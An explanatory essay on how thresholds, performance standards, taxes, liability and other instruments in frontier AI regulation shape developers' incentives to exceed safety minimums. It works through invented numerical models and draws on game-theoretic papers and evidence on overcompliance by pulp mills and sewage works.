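# Thresholds, performance standards and prices in frontier AI regulation: what each gives developers a reason to do

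## What do thresholds, performance standards and prices each ask of an AI developer?

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, technical standards and company commitments that apply to the most capable general-purpose AI models and the firms that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of it relies on fixed lines. A developer's obligations depend on which side of a line its model falls when measured on some property, such as the amount of computation used to train it or its score on a test. Environmental regulators faced the same design problem decades earlier. They use fixed lines, but they also tax pollution, issue permits that firms can trade, and make polluters pay for damage. The choice among these tools matters most for a firm that already meets its obligations, because only some of them reward further improvement.

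### Externality and marginal incentive

A shopper at a checkout takes a disposable plastic bag. The shopper gets the convenience, and most of the cost of the litter lands on other people. Economists call a cost of this kind an externality: harm that falls on people other than the one who decides, and that the decider does not pay for. EPA (2024), the United States Environmental Protection Agency, uses a factory whose pollution harms households downwind in the theory appendix to its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*, and writes the problem as a sum:

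marginal social cost = marginal private cost + marginal social damage

"Marginal" means "of one more unit". The factory's owner counts only the first term on the right, so the factory produces more than it would if the owner paid both. In theory, the same applies to an AI developer deciding whether to test a model for another month. The developer bears the cost of salaries and delayed sales, while strangers bear much of the harm that the extra month might have prevented. Some of that harm comes back to the developer through lost customers or lawsuits, and the externality is the rest.

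If the shop charges five cents a bag, a shopper who would otherwise take four saves five cents by taking three, another five by taking two, and so on down to none. That saving on each bag is the shopper's marginal incentive. An AI developer's marginal incentive is what it gains or loses by being slightly safer than it already is. If the shop replaces the charge with a limit of three bags per customer, a shopper with four has to put one back, but a shopper with three saves nothing by taking two.

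Shoppers follow this arithmetic only roughly. In its chapter on policy instruments, EPA (2024) describes research in which a fee on disposable bags cut their use by more than 40% but a subsidy for reusable bags had no effect, although the standard model predicts similar responses to both. EPA attributes the difference to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. A company with a finance department may follow the model more closely than a shopper does, but that is a guess, and research on bags can't show how AI developers would respond.

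Bags are easy to count. Safety is harder, and any talk of "one more unit" of it needs a unit. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, offer one for deliberate misuse. They estimate the expected yearly harm from each route of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm when it does. They then subtract the harm that attackers would have done without AI. With invented numbers: if a model adds 100 attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success and $5 million of damage, it adds $10 million of expected harm. A safeguard that halves the chance of success removes $5 million of that. Say the safeguard costs $2 million. Society comes out $3 million ahead, and a developer that faces no rule and no lawsuits comes out $2 million behind. Each instrument described here is an attempt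 to change the developer's side of that account. The dollar unit is only an aid to reasoning, though. Anterola and colleagues describe the inputs to their own cyber model as illustrative, and for biological risk they found the evidence too thin to support a number at all.

### Three kinds of threshold

A pass mark is a minimum safety level that a model or developer must reach; below it, the regulator bars or penalises deployment. The clearest AI example is China's standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025 according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), an English translation from a research centre at Georgetown University. According to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, at least 90% of a model's answers to 1,000 questions must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of 300 questions that it ought to refuse. The same site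 notes that GB/T means the standard is recommended, but that it becomes an obligation in practice when regulators cite it in enforcement. CSET doubts how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the competition among Chinese developers.

The standard grew out of an earlier Chinese technical document. ETO's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* gives that document's definition of the qualifying rate, which is the share of samples that contain none of 31 listed safety risks. On that definition, a mildly offensive sample lowers a developer's rate as much as a dangerous one.

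A trigger threshold is a line above which extra legal duties begin. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps used to measure training compute. Regulators use compute as a stand-in for capability. Compute doesn't measure how careful a developer is, so a scrupulous developer and a reckless one that train on the same amount fall on the same side of the threshold.

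A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, judged by evaluations, at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its safety policy, rates a model "High" for cyber risk if, among other things, it can automate whole cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets. Anterola and colleagues cite a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies. Companies define these thresholds differently. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on whether a model adds expected harm "at severe scale", while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so the same model can reach OpenAI's "High" level without triggering DeepMind's.

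The phrase "exceed the threshold" is therefore ambiguous. A model that exceeds a pass mark has done well, one that exceeds a trigger threshold gives its developer new duties, whatever its merits, and one that exceeds a capability threshold has turned out to be dangerous. The effect of extra safety work also differs. Better safeguards can lift a model over a pass mark, but they can't change the amount of compute used to train it. Where a capability threshold depends on the model's underlying ability, safeguards don't change which side the model is on, because refusals and access limits restrain an ability without removing it. However, once a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer must show that its safeguards are strong enough, and this second test works like a pass mark.

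Each of these lines creates what economists call a notch, a point where a small change in behaviour causes a jump in cost or benefit. In the bag example, the limit of three creates a notch but the five-cent charge does not.

### Two meanings of "performance-based"

Critics of fixed thresholds sometimes propose performance-based rules instead. "Performance-based" has at least two meanings, and under one of them the rule may be another fixed threshold.

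In the first sense, a performance standard is a rule that sets the required outcome and leaves the method to the firm. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, report that regulators and researchers at a workshop generally agreed on roughly this definition. In one of their examples, a loose performance standard requires a railway to keep trackside vegetation from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, while a tight one requires it to keep vegetation at least three feet from the track. Under either standard, the railway can choose between mowing and weedkiller. The opposite is a design standard, which prescribes the method. For AI, it might require every developer to use one named safety-training technique.

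The three-foot rule is plainly a fixed line. So is an emissions limit, which the legal scholar Cary Coglianese gives as the model case of a performance standard in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017). Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues likewise observe in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* that a performance standard often takes the form of a threshold the firm must stay above or below. The part of the Chinese standard that requires 90% acceptable answers is both a threshold and a performance standard, because it sets a pass mark for the model's answers without prescribing how the developer reaches it.

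In the second sense, a rule is performance-based when the reward rises with performance. EPA's example is the tradable performance standard, under which firms that beat the regulator's standard earn credits in proportion to the margin and sell them to firms that fall short. The United States used such a scheme to phase lead out of petrol. Unlike a plain limit, it rewarded a refinery that already complied for cutting lead further, because the refinery could sell the extra credits. Coglianese and colleagues mention looser versions, US programmes that offered alternative requirements to companies with a superior record, including one for "exemplary" road haulage firms. In these programmes, better performance earned different treatment in steps rather than in proportion.

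Comparisons of thresholds with performance-based rules need to keep these two senses apart. The first sense distinguishes rules about results from rules about methods, and a developer past the line may gain nothing more under either. Only rules of the second kind change the marginal incentive past the line. Showing that a rule is flexible in the first sense therefore doesn't show that it offers the rewards of the second.

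Much frontier AI policy fits neither description well. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer describe rules that direct firms to plan towards a public goal but let them choose how to pursue it. Each firm must assess and manage its own risks, and the regulator checks whether it does. AI companies' safety frameworks are close to this type. Anterola and colleagues note that emerging laws, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, increasingly require such frameworks. They also criticize companies for setting the frameworks' capability thresholds ad hoc, with limited justification, and for often relying on internal tests that outsiders cannot check. Where the law requires a framework but lets the company set the thresholds, the company has some say in how soon its obligations begin.

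Disclosure rules, another related approach, require a firm to publish information and leave others to decide how to respond. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) predicts that published and verified safety practices would set off a "race to the top" among developers. The evidence from the most studied environmental case, a US register of toxic releases, is mixed. Some of the studies the EPA reviewed found that the firms whose share prices fell most later cut their reported emissions most, but another found no negative effect on share prices.

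### Instruments that put a price on risk

A price-based instrument is a charge or reward that varies with the amount of risk or harm. Nearly all experience with these instruments comes from regulating pollution, and the definitions below follow the EPA's, with the developer in place of the polluter.

- **Tax:** the developer pays a set amount for each unit of harm or risk, and so cuts risk until the next cut would cost more than the tax it saves.
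- **Tradable permit:** the government fixes the total amount of risk and hands out or auctions permits for it; developers buy and sell them, and the market sets the price.
- **Subsidy:** the government pays for each unit of reduction.
- **Strict liability:** the developer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was.
- **Negligence:** the developer pays for harm only if it took less than reasonable care.

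A tax and a subsidy at the same rate reward the next safety improvement equally, but they affect the size of the industry differently. A subsidy lowers a firm's costs and can draw in new producers, so each firm may become cleaner while total pollution rises.

Negligence is the exception because it sets a standard of its own, reasonable care. If a court would regard the $2 million safeguard as part of that standard, then in the simplest model a developer without the safeguard expects to pay for the full $10 million of harm. A developer with it pays nothing, even though $5 million of expected harm remains. The developer therefore has a strong reason to buy that safeguard, but the rule gives it no reason to add another, just as if it had cleared a pass mark. Under strict liability, the developer would still owe the remaining $5 million, so it would have a reason to look for the next safeguard,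 provided that courts can trace the harm and the developer can pay.

Liability also differs from a tax in timing. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, sort AI rules by whether they prevent harm or respond to it, and place liability in both groups because it compensates victims afterwards and the prospect of paying influences the developer beforehand. A tax on risk requires an estimate before anything has gone wrong, while liability is assessed after the damage, which makes measurement easier but means that someone has already been harmed. Compulsory insurance moves some of the estimating forward again, since the insurer has to set a premium in advance and can charge risky developers more.

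A regulator can also combine a standard with a price by letting firms exceed the standard if they pay a tax on the excess emissions. The tax gives firms a steady reason to improve until they meet the standard, but none to go further. Tradable credits give firms a reason to improve whether or not they already meet the standard.

The last column of the table is based on economic reasoning of this kind, not on observations of AI developers. "Nothing" in that column means nothing from the rule itself; a customer may still pay for a safer model.

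| Instrument | What someone has to measure | What the developer gains from one more unit of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | A safety result, against a minimum | Permission to deploy if the unit carries it over the line; otherwise nothing |
| Trigger threshold set in compute | FLOP used in training | Nothing; only a smaller training run avoids the duties |
| Capability threshold | Dangerous ability, by evaluation | Below the line, nothing; above it, leave to proceed once safeguards are strong enough |
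| Design standard | Whether the developer uses the prescribed method | Nothing beyond compliance |
| Performance standard with a fixed limit | The outcome, against the limit | Compliance if the unit carries it over the line; otherwise nothing |
| Tradable performance standard | The distance between outcome and standard | The price of one credit |
| Management-based regulation | Plans, risk assessments and whether the firm follows them | Nothing directly; the firm's own plan may call for more |
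| Disclosure | What the developer publishes, and whether it is true | Whatever customers, investors and the public give for it |
| Tax | The amount of risk or harm | The tax on one unit |
| Tradable permit | The amount of risk or harm, for each developer and in total | The price of one permit |
| Subsidy | The reduction from a baseline | The payment for one unit |
| Strict liability | Harm that has happened, and who caused it | The fall in expected compensation |
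| Negligence | Harm, its cause, and the care the developer took | Freedom from liability if the unit completes reasonable care; past that point, nothing |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer's estimate of risk | The fall in the premium, if the insurer can detect the improvement |

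## Does a pass mark give a developer any reason to be safer than it requires?

A pass mark gives a developer no reward for being safer than it requires. The model below, which uses invented numbers, compares a pass mark with a charge on risk that starts from the same level of safety. It assumes a simple profit-maximising firm, and OpenAI or Google DeepMind may behave differently.

### One level of safety, two ways to reach it

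Let s be the safety of an AI model on a scale from 0 to 1. Reaching s costs the developer 50s² million dollars, so each improvement costs more than the one before. The expected harm to outsiders is 60(1 − s) million dollars, which is $60 million if the developer does nothing and zero if the model is perfectly safe. If no rule requires safety and no customer cares about it, the developer picks s = 0.

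The total cost to society is the sum of the two:

50s² + 60(1 − s)

At any level s, a little more safety costs the developer $(100 × s) million per unit and spares outsiders $60 million of harm per unit. The two are equal at s = 0.6. Extra safety prevents more harm than it costs below that level and less above it. At 0.6, the developer spends $18 million and outsiders bear $24 million of harm, for a total of $42 million.

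A regulator can get the developer to a safety level of 0.6 by setting a pass mark there, and the developer will spend $18 million and stop. The regulator can instead charge $60 million per unit of remaining risk, so that the developer's bill equals the harm it leaves. The developer then minimises the same sum as society, its safety spending plus the remaining harm, and also chooses 0.6. An observer couldn't tell from the safety level alone which rule was in force.

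Now suppose better methods cut the cost of safety from 50s² to 40s². Under the pass mark, the developer stays at 0.6, spends $14.4 million and saves $3.6 million. Raising safety to 0.61 would cost it about $0.5 million more and earn it nothing. Under the charge, extra safety now costs 80s per unit and still saves 60, so the developer raises safety to 0.75, where the two are equal. It spends $22.5 million on safety and pays a charge of $15 million. Its total falls from $42 million to $37.5 million, a saving of $4.5 million.

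| Amounts in millions of dollars | Pass mark of 0.6 | Charge of 60 per unit of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safety level, old methods | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Developer's spending on safety | 18 | 18 |
| Charge paid | 0 | 24 |
| Harm to outsiders | 24 | 24 |
| Safety level, better methods | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Developer's spending on safety | 14.4 | 22.5 |
| Charge paid | 0 | 15 |
| Harm to outsiders | 24 | 15 |
| Developer's saving from the better methods | 3.6 | 4.5 |

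So under the pass mark the developer gets the whole benefit of the better methods and the harm to outsiders stays the same, whereas under the charge that harm falls by $9 million.

The charge also makes the better methods worth more to the developer. If it stayed at 0.6, it would save $3.6 million, the same as under the pass mark. Moving to 0.75 adds $8.1 million in safety work but takes $9 million off the charge, saving a further $0.9 million. If the research behind the new methods costs $4 million, a developer facing the charge will pay for it and one facing the pass mark won't. Whatever the numbers, if both developers start from the same level, the one facing the charge saves at least as much, because it can always stay at that level. The savings can also be equal. For example, a new method that took a flat $3.6 million off the bill, without making the next step any cheaper, would leave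 the developer at 0.6 under either rule.

A regulator could respond by raising the pass mark to 0.75. Outsiders would then be as safe as under the charge, but the developer would spend $22.5 million, $4.5 million more than before it found a better method. A developer that expected this would have a reason to hide the method or not to look for it. The increase discourages research because it depends on the developer's progress. If the regulator were going to raise the mark to 0.75 anyway, the developer would have to spend about $28.1 million with the old methods, so the better method would save it $5.6 million, more than under the charge.

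Before the improvement, the developer pays $42 million in total under the charge, compared with $18 million under the pass mark. If a model would earn it $30 million before these costs, the developer would launch it under the pass mark but not under the charge. Not launching is a good outcome if the model is worth only that $30 million to everyone combined, because its full cost is $42 million, but a bad one if users would have gained more than $12 million on top of what they paid.

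These results depend on many assumptions. They assume that the regulator can measure s exactly and always catches a violation, and that nothing apart from the rule rewards safety. They also assume that the regulator knows the harm from a unit of risk, and that this is $60 million for every unit, which is a poor description of a catastrophe. To set the right pass mark, the regulator must also know the developer's costs, whereas the right charge depends only on the harm.

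The claim that nobody exceeds a pass mark comes from assuming that a developer earns the same from deployment however safe its model is. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) make this assumption in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* and prove a version of the claim. They show that when a regulator only sets a minimum safety level, every developer that takes part submits a model that exactly meets it. They use this result as the baseline for an auction that would reward safer models. The result follows almost directly from the assumption, and it no longer holds if safer models earn more.

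### When the pass mark changes anything

Before asking who goes past the line, it is worth asking who bothers to reach it. A profit-maximising developer complies only if the penalty it expects for not complying is larger than the cost of complying:

chance of being caught × penalty > cost of complying

In the example, compliance costs $18 million with the old methods. If the regulator catches one violation in five, the penalty has to exceed $90 million to deter violations. With the better methods, the penalty has to exceed only $72 million. Cheaper safety therefore makes a pass mark easier to enforce, even though it doesn't lead any developer to go beyond the mark.

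The penalty in this condition includes lost sales if the regulator takes the model off the market, which for a successful product may far exceed any fine. The cost of complying includes losses from delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a company that holds back a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. If the delay costs the developer in the example another $12 million, compliance costs $30 million in total, and the penalty must exceed $150 million to meet the condition.

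A flat penalty that is too small to make a developer comply also gives it no reason to come close. A developer at 0.5 expects the same fine as a developer at 0, so once it has decided to break the rule, it chooses the safety level it would have chosen without the rule, unless larger shortfalls are easier to detect or carry heavier fines.

The pass mark also has to be higher than the level of safety the developer would choose without regulation. If customers already lead a developer to choose a level of 0.5, a pass mark of 0.3 changes nothing, and the regulator can't take credit for the developer's compliance. Finally, a developer can comply by not launching a model, and will do so if the model would earn less than the $18 million it costs to pass.

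### Reasons to exceed it

At the pass mark of 0.6, further safety costs the developer $60 million per unit, or roughly $600,000 for an increase of 0.01. The developer will make the increase if something other than the rule makes it worth more than it costs.

Several rewards together can give a developer reason to exceed the pass mark even when none of them would alone. Suppose customers would pay an extra $35 million per unit of safety, and each unit also saves the developer $30 million in expected compensation to victims. The developer would choose a safety level of 0.35 if it had only the customers' payments and 0.3 if it had only the liability savings, both well below the mark. Together the two rewards are worth $65 million per unit, so the developer chooses 0.65, which is above the mark.

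This also qualifies the earlier result about innovation. With the better methods, the cost of further safety at the mark drops from $60 million to $48 million per unit. If customers pay $50 million per unit of safety, the developer stays at the mark of 0.6 before the improvement and rises to 0.625 after it. Cheaper methods can therefore raise safety under a pass mark too, but only where an outside reward is already almost large enough to make exceeding the mark worthwhile.

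There is some direct evidence that customers will pay for certain protections. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each respondent chose six times between two hypothetical subscription plans, or neither. The plans differed in price, whether people at the company reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou estimates from these choices that users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their chats, more than for either of the other protections. Respondents didn't spend real money, and Zou works at a private company, Profound, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

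The bigger limitation is that the $11.20 pays for privacy, which protects the person who buys it. A safeguard that stops a stranger from using the model to break into a hospital's computers mostly protects people other than the subscriber, and the survey didn't estimate what users would pay for that. Users may also fail to reward safeguards they can't see. Zou finds that nearly everyone worries about privacy, but whether they act on that worry depends on what they know about a company's practices. Similarly, 76% of people who had used Anthropic's assistant, Claude, placed it among their three most trusted platforms, against 41% of those who had heard of it but not used it. Zou interprets this as trust earned through use, though it could partly be that people who trust a product are more likely to try it. Either way, customers learn very little from ordinary use about how a model responds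 to a determined attacker.

Measurement error gives a developer a reason to aim somewhat above the pass mark, because a model that only just meets the requirement will often fail the test. On the Chinese standard's 1,000 questions, a model whose true rate of acceptable answers is exactly the required 90% passes only about half the time, if the questions are a random draw. A model with a true rate of 92% passes about 99% of the time, and a developer with a valuable product may think that worth the extra work. With 100 questions, the model would need a true rate of about 95% for similar confidence, so a less precise test can lead to safer models. But the developer only needs a margin large enough to cover the error, and it needs less if it can retake the test until it passes. The margin also applies only to what the test measures, so a developer that passes comfortably may have done nothing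 about risks that the questions leave out.

If a developer expects the pass mark to rise, building to a stricter standard now can be cheaper than rebuilding later. In the example, going from 0.6 to 0.7 with the old methods costs an extra $6.5 million. If the same change would cost $10 million after launch, the developer should make it now when it puts the chance of a stricter mark above 65%. But a developer may also have a reason to hide its progress, as described earlier, to avoid provoking the regulator. Which reason is stronger depends on whether the developer thinks its own results will influence the next rule. A small developer probably doesn't, but a market leader whose models set everyone's idea of what is feasible has reason to worry that they will.

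**Reputation.** *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on tracing responsibility for harm done by AI systems, observes that large technology companies increasingly promote their safety measures to stand out from competitors. This is evidence about marketing, and doesn't establish that any company exceeded a minimum or that customers could tell. Companies also partly share a reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers what an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 American reactor accident, would mean for the reputation of the whole industry. If a disaster at one of five similar companies damaged all five equally, each would bear a fifth of the loss, and so would have less reason to prevent the disaster than if it bore the whole loss itself.

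Under strict liability, a developer that has met the pass mark still has a reason to prevent harm. The *International AI Safety Report* makes the general point that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source. Its example of a harm that falls outside the market is non-consensual intimate imagery, whose victims are usually not the system's users.

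These reasons are enough to conclude that some firms exceed a pass mark, but they are weaker grounds for expecting much overcompliance on the risks that frontier AI rules mostly target. Customers, reputation and liability give developers the most reason to exceed the mark when harm is visible and someone connects it to the product, and a safety margin covers only what the test measures. There is little direct evidence on AI developers, and measurements of overcompliance come mainly from firms under environmental rules. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds limited evidence on how well these work in the long term.

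### When one firm builds the model and another adapts it

The discussion so far has assumed that a single developer does all the safety work. In practice, many AI products pass through at least two companies. One builds a general-purpose model, and another adapts it for a use such as medical screening or customer service. A regulator then has to decide which of them must meet the pass mark, and each company can leave some of the work to the other. Two theoretical papers examine this problem and reach different conclusions about weak rules.

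Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, set up a game between a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts its model:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies.
2. The companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model to some level of safety, at a cost equal to the square of that level.
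4. The specialist raises the safety further, at a cost equal to the square of the increase, or walks away.
5. The product earns revenue in proportion to its final safety.

Step 5 means that buyers pay for safety, so both companies invest in it even without a rule. In the simplest case, revenue equals the final safety level and the companies split it evenly. Each company gets half a unit of revenue for each unit of safety it adds, so it contributes 0.25. The final safety level is 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

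Suppose the regulator now requires a final safety level of 0.49 and puts the duty on the specialist alone. The product was already at 0.5, but the rule changes what happens if the developer does nothing. Without the rule, the specialist would still have added only 0.25, and the developer's revenue would have fallen with the quality of the product. With the rule, the specialist must supply the whole 0.49 or leave the market. Supplying it costs 0.240 and earns 0.245, so the specialist just about stays. The developer also collects 0.245 but spends nothing, so it does better than the 0.1875 it earned without the rule. Final safety therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

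The same arithmetic gives the outcome for other minimum levels, again with an even split:

| Minimum imposed on the specialist | Safety supplied by the developer | Final safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

A very low minimum has no effect, because the developer would lose too much revenue by letting safety fall that far. A high minimum raises safety. A minimum above 0.375 but below 0.5 lowers it, by about a quarter at the bottom of that range.

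In their worked example, Laufer and colleagues let the companies renegotiate the revenue split once they know the rule. The developer then takes about 88% of the revenue and does half the safety work, the specialist makes no profit, and the final safety level is again 0.49. They also prove that, with costs of this shape, for every split that gives both companies a share, some weak minimum backfires.

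Minimums on both companies work much better in this model. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, final safety doubles and each company's profit also rises, from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both companies would have liked to agree to this beforehand, but without a pass mark the specialist's promise wouldn't have been credible, because once the developer had done its part, the specialist would have gained by doing less than it promised.

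Laufer and colleagues find another reason for overcompliance in a version of the game where companies invest in both safety and performance. When work on one makes the other cheaper, companies subject to a minimum exceed it because the extra safety costs them less. Whether this describes frontier AI depends on the type of safety work. Training a model to follow instructions reliably may well make it more useful, but blocking legitimate security researchers along with attackers does not.

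Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider of a language model and several companies that compete with each other while using it. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies with chatbots. When a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency pays, through lost reputation or a penalty. The steps run as follows:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, for instance by collecting training data.
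2. It bargains with each company over the fee for using the model.
3. Each company decides how much safety training to add.
4. The companies compete for customers.

Further safety data reduces accidents, but by less and less, while each additional piece of data costs the same. A company therefore keeps adding data until the next piece isn't worth buying. That stopping point depends on the total amount of safety training, whoever supplied it. If n is the provider's contribution, measured by how useful it is to the company, and k is the level at which the company would stop, then

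company's addition = k − n, or zero if n is already larger than k

Suppose k is 100, so each company brings its final product up to a total of 100. If the provider contributes 30, each company adds 70, and if the provider contributes nothing, each company adds 100. A legal minimum of 80 on the companies changes nothing, because they would reach 100 anyway. A minimum of 120 raises the total to 120. The minimum never reduces safety, whatever its level, so it no longer backfires. A minimum on the provider is also harmless, but it may achieve less than it seems to. If it raises the provider's contribution from 30 to 50, each company adds 50 instead of 70, and the final product is no safer. The product becomes safer only if the minimum pushes the provider's contribution above 100.

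Tsoy does find that the provider may invest too little in safety, because its work benefits every company that uses the model but it recovers only part of that benefit in fees. For example, a safety improvement might cost the provider $6 million and be worth $1 million to each of ten companies. If the provider can bargain for only half of each gain, it would collect $5 million and so wouldn't make the improvement, even though the companies would together gain $10 million. The companies themselves generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because each wants to take customers from its rivals.

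Making the provider liable for accidents doesn't necessarily improve safety. In an extension of the model, Tsoy finds that dividing an existing liability between the provider and the companies leaves safety unchanged, because the provider passes its share on through higher fees. Adding new liability raises investment in safety if the companies can reduce those accidents. If they mostly can't, it reduces the profits that pay for safety and can lower investment.

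A weak minimum backfires in the model of Laufer and colleagues but not in Tsoy's. Tsoy attributes their result to their simplified costs and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The shape of the costs seems to matter most here. In the game of Laufer and colleagues, each further bit of safety costs the specialist more than the last, so it adds only 0.25, however little the developer has done. If the developer cuts its effort, final safety falls by the same amount, and the loss of revenue deters it from doing so. A minimum on the specialist removes that deterrent, because the specialist must then make up any shortfall below the minimum. In Tsoy's model each piece of data costs the same, and the companies already make up for anything the provider leaves out, so a minimum below the point where they would stop anyway gives the provider no new opportunity to do less.

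The timing of the bargain also matters. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the companies agree on the split before anyone invests, so a developer that then does less keeps its percentage. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fees after investing, so if it has left more work to its customers, the model is worth less to them and they pay less for it. The prospect of a lower fee protects safety in cases where the provider alone would have gone further than the point where the companies stop.

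Neither paper tests its assumptions on actual AI companies. Both assume that nobody breaks the rule, Laufer and colleagues because penalties are strict and Tsoy because enforcement is perfect and fines are large enough. Both also assume that companies make more money when their products are safer. In both models, companies ignore harm to people outside the market, the term 60(1 − s) in the earlier example. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and deals with smaller errors that more data can steadily reduce. If a chatbot misquotes a cancellation policy, the travel agency will plausibly fix what the provider didn't. If a model can help an attacker break into computer networks, the agency probably has neither the means to remove that ability nor a commercial reason to try, and a pass mark that applied only to the agency would barely change the provider's incentives.

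## What did firms do under environmental standards and under environmental prices?

Environmental regulators have used fixed limits and prices for decades, and economists have measured how firms responded. The evidence comes from paper mills, sewage works, power plants, refineries and factories, not AI developers. It does test the simple model's predictions that a firm stops improving once it meets a fixed limit and that a firm facing a charge keeps improving. Many firms under fixed limits polluted far less than the limits allowed, for reasons the simple model leaves out. Firms facing a price did make further cuts, but the size of those cuts depended on how high the price was and whether it lasted.

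### Plants that discharge far less than they may

In the United States, a factory or sewage works needs a permit to discharge wastewater into a river. The permit limits how much of each pollutant the plant may release, and a plant overcomplies when it releases less than the limit.

Shimshack and Ward (2007), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, followed 251 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills in 28 states over 168 months between 1990 and 2004. They tracked biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen microbes use up in breaking down the waste (leaving less for fish), and suspended solids, the particles that cloud the water. On average, the mills released 38% of the oxygen demand and 31% of the solids their permits allowed. Only about 1% of mills broke a limit in an average month.

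A mill can choose a target for its discharges but can't control the result exactly, because bacteria do much of the cleaning, often in outdoor basins, and they respond to temperature, light and acidity. Suppose a mill's monthly discharge follows a bell curve around its target, with a standard deviation of 20% of the limit. If the mill aims for 80% of the limit, it will exceed the limit about twice a year. If it aims for 50%, it will exceed it about once in thirteen years. A mill with half the variation could aim for 75% and run the same low risk. So a mill that discharges half its limit may just be leaving room for bad months, as an AI developer might aim for 92% on a test that requires 90%. Even mills that typically released less than half their permitted oxygen demand committed about half of the violations for that pollutant.

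If this explanation is right, plants with more erratic discharges should aim for lower discharges. Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz (2006), in *Do Plants Overcomply with Water Pollution Regulations?*, found this pattern in monthly figures from plants across the country between 1991 and 1999. But they also argue that plants overcomply even after allowing for the safety margin.

*Over-compliance in Point Source Water Pollution* (Horowitz, 2001), an earlier progress report to the EPA from the same line of research, estimates how much over-compliance would remain if discharges were perfectly predictable. Most of the plants were sewage works, which usually had a limit of 30 milligrams of oxygen demand per litre and often released around 6, or 20% of the limit. Horowitz excluded plants whose discharges had changed abruptly, so as not to mistake the effects of new equipment or new managers for randomness.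 From the remaining 764, he estimated that plants with perfectly predictable discharges would still release only about 60% of what their permits allowed. For a plant at 20%, half of the gap between its discharges and its limit would then be a safety margin against unpredictable discharges, and the other half would have some other cause. This split is rough, because 20% is an example rather than the average for the 764 plants, and no real plant has perfectly predictable discharges.

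Horowitz thinks the rest is mainly due to pressure from local communities. He adds that managers may not realise how far below the limit they are, because the monthly figures vary so much. His estimates of the community effects are imprecise, however. Between 10% and 25% of plants did not overcomply, and some of these were seriously in breach. Small plants in poorer communities were more likely to violate their permits. Community pressure therefore seems a poor substitute for a legal minimum.

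Another possible explanation is that treatment equipment comes in large units, so a plant that has bought one can clean its water further at almost no cost. Shimshack and Ward cite earlier work by McClelland and Horowitz, who rejected this explanation for paper mills. The mills they studied released about half of what they were allowed, and cutting further would still have cost them money.

### Fines change the behaviour of plants that already comply

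Shimshack and Ward mainly studied enforcement. When a state fines one mill, the other mills there have reason to think the regulator has become stricter. They therefore compared each mill's usual discharges with its discharges in the year after the state fined another mill, allowing for the season, inspections and long-run trends.

After such a fine, average discharges fell by 2.4% of the permitted level. Because the mills were already far below their limits, this was a cut of about 6% in actual oxygen demand and about 8% in solids. Discharges fell at mills from the cleanest quarter to the dirtiest tenth, and fell more at the dirtier ones. Most of the reduction came from mills that were already within their limits.

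A mill that could control its discharges exactly would have no reason to react in this way. For a mill that can't, the expected cost of a slightly dirtier target is roughly

chance that the regulator fines a violation × increase in the expected penalty if it does

When a regulator fines a neighbouring mill, a mill expects a higher penalty for its own violations, so it aims for lower discharges. Shimshack and Ward found that, for oxygen-demanding waste, the mills that responded most were those whose discharges fluctuated in ways that put them at greatest risk of an accidental violation. Discharges of solids also fell, apparently because the same treatment removes both pollutants.

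Roughly 600 monthly reports from mills showed a violation, and regulators issued 39 fines averaging $32,700, so the expected fine for a month in violation was about $2,100. That seems too small to explain the mills' response by itself. Shimshack and Ward suggest that mills treat a fine as a sign that the regulator is willing to impose harsher penalties.

The result depends on those 39 fines, which came from only 13 states, and on discharges that the mills reported themselves. False reporting is a crime, and Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported differently when inspectors were present. They explain why discharges vary from year to year but don't try to explain why the average is so low.

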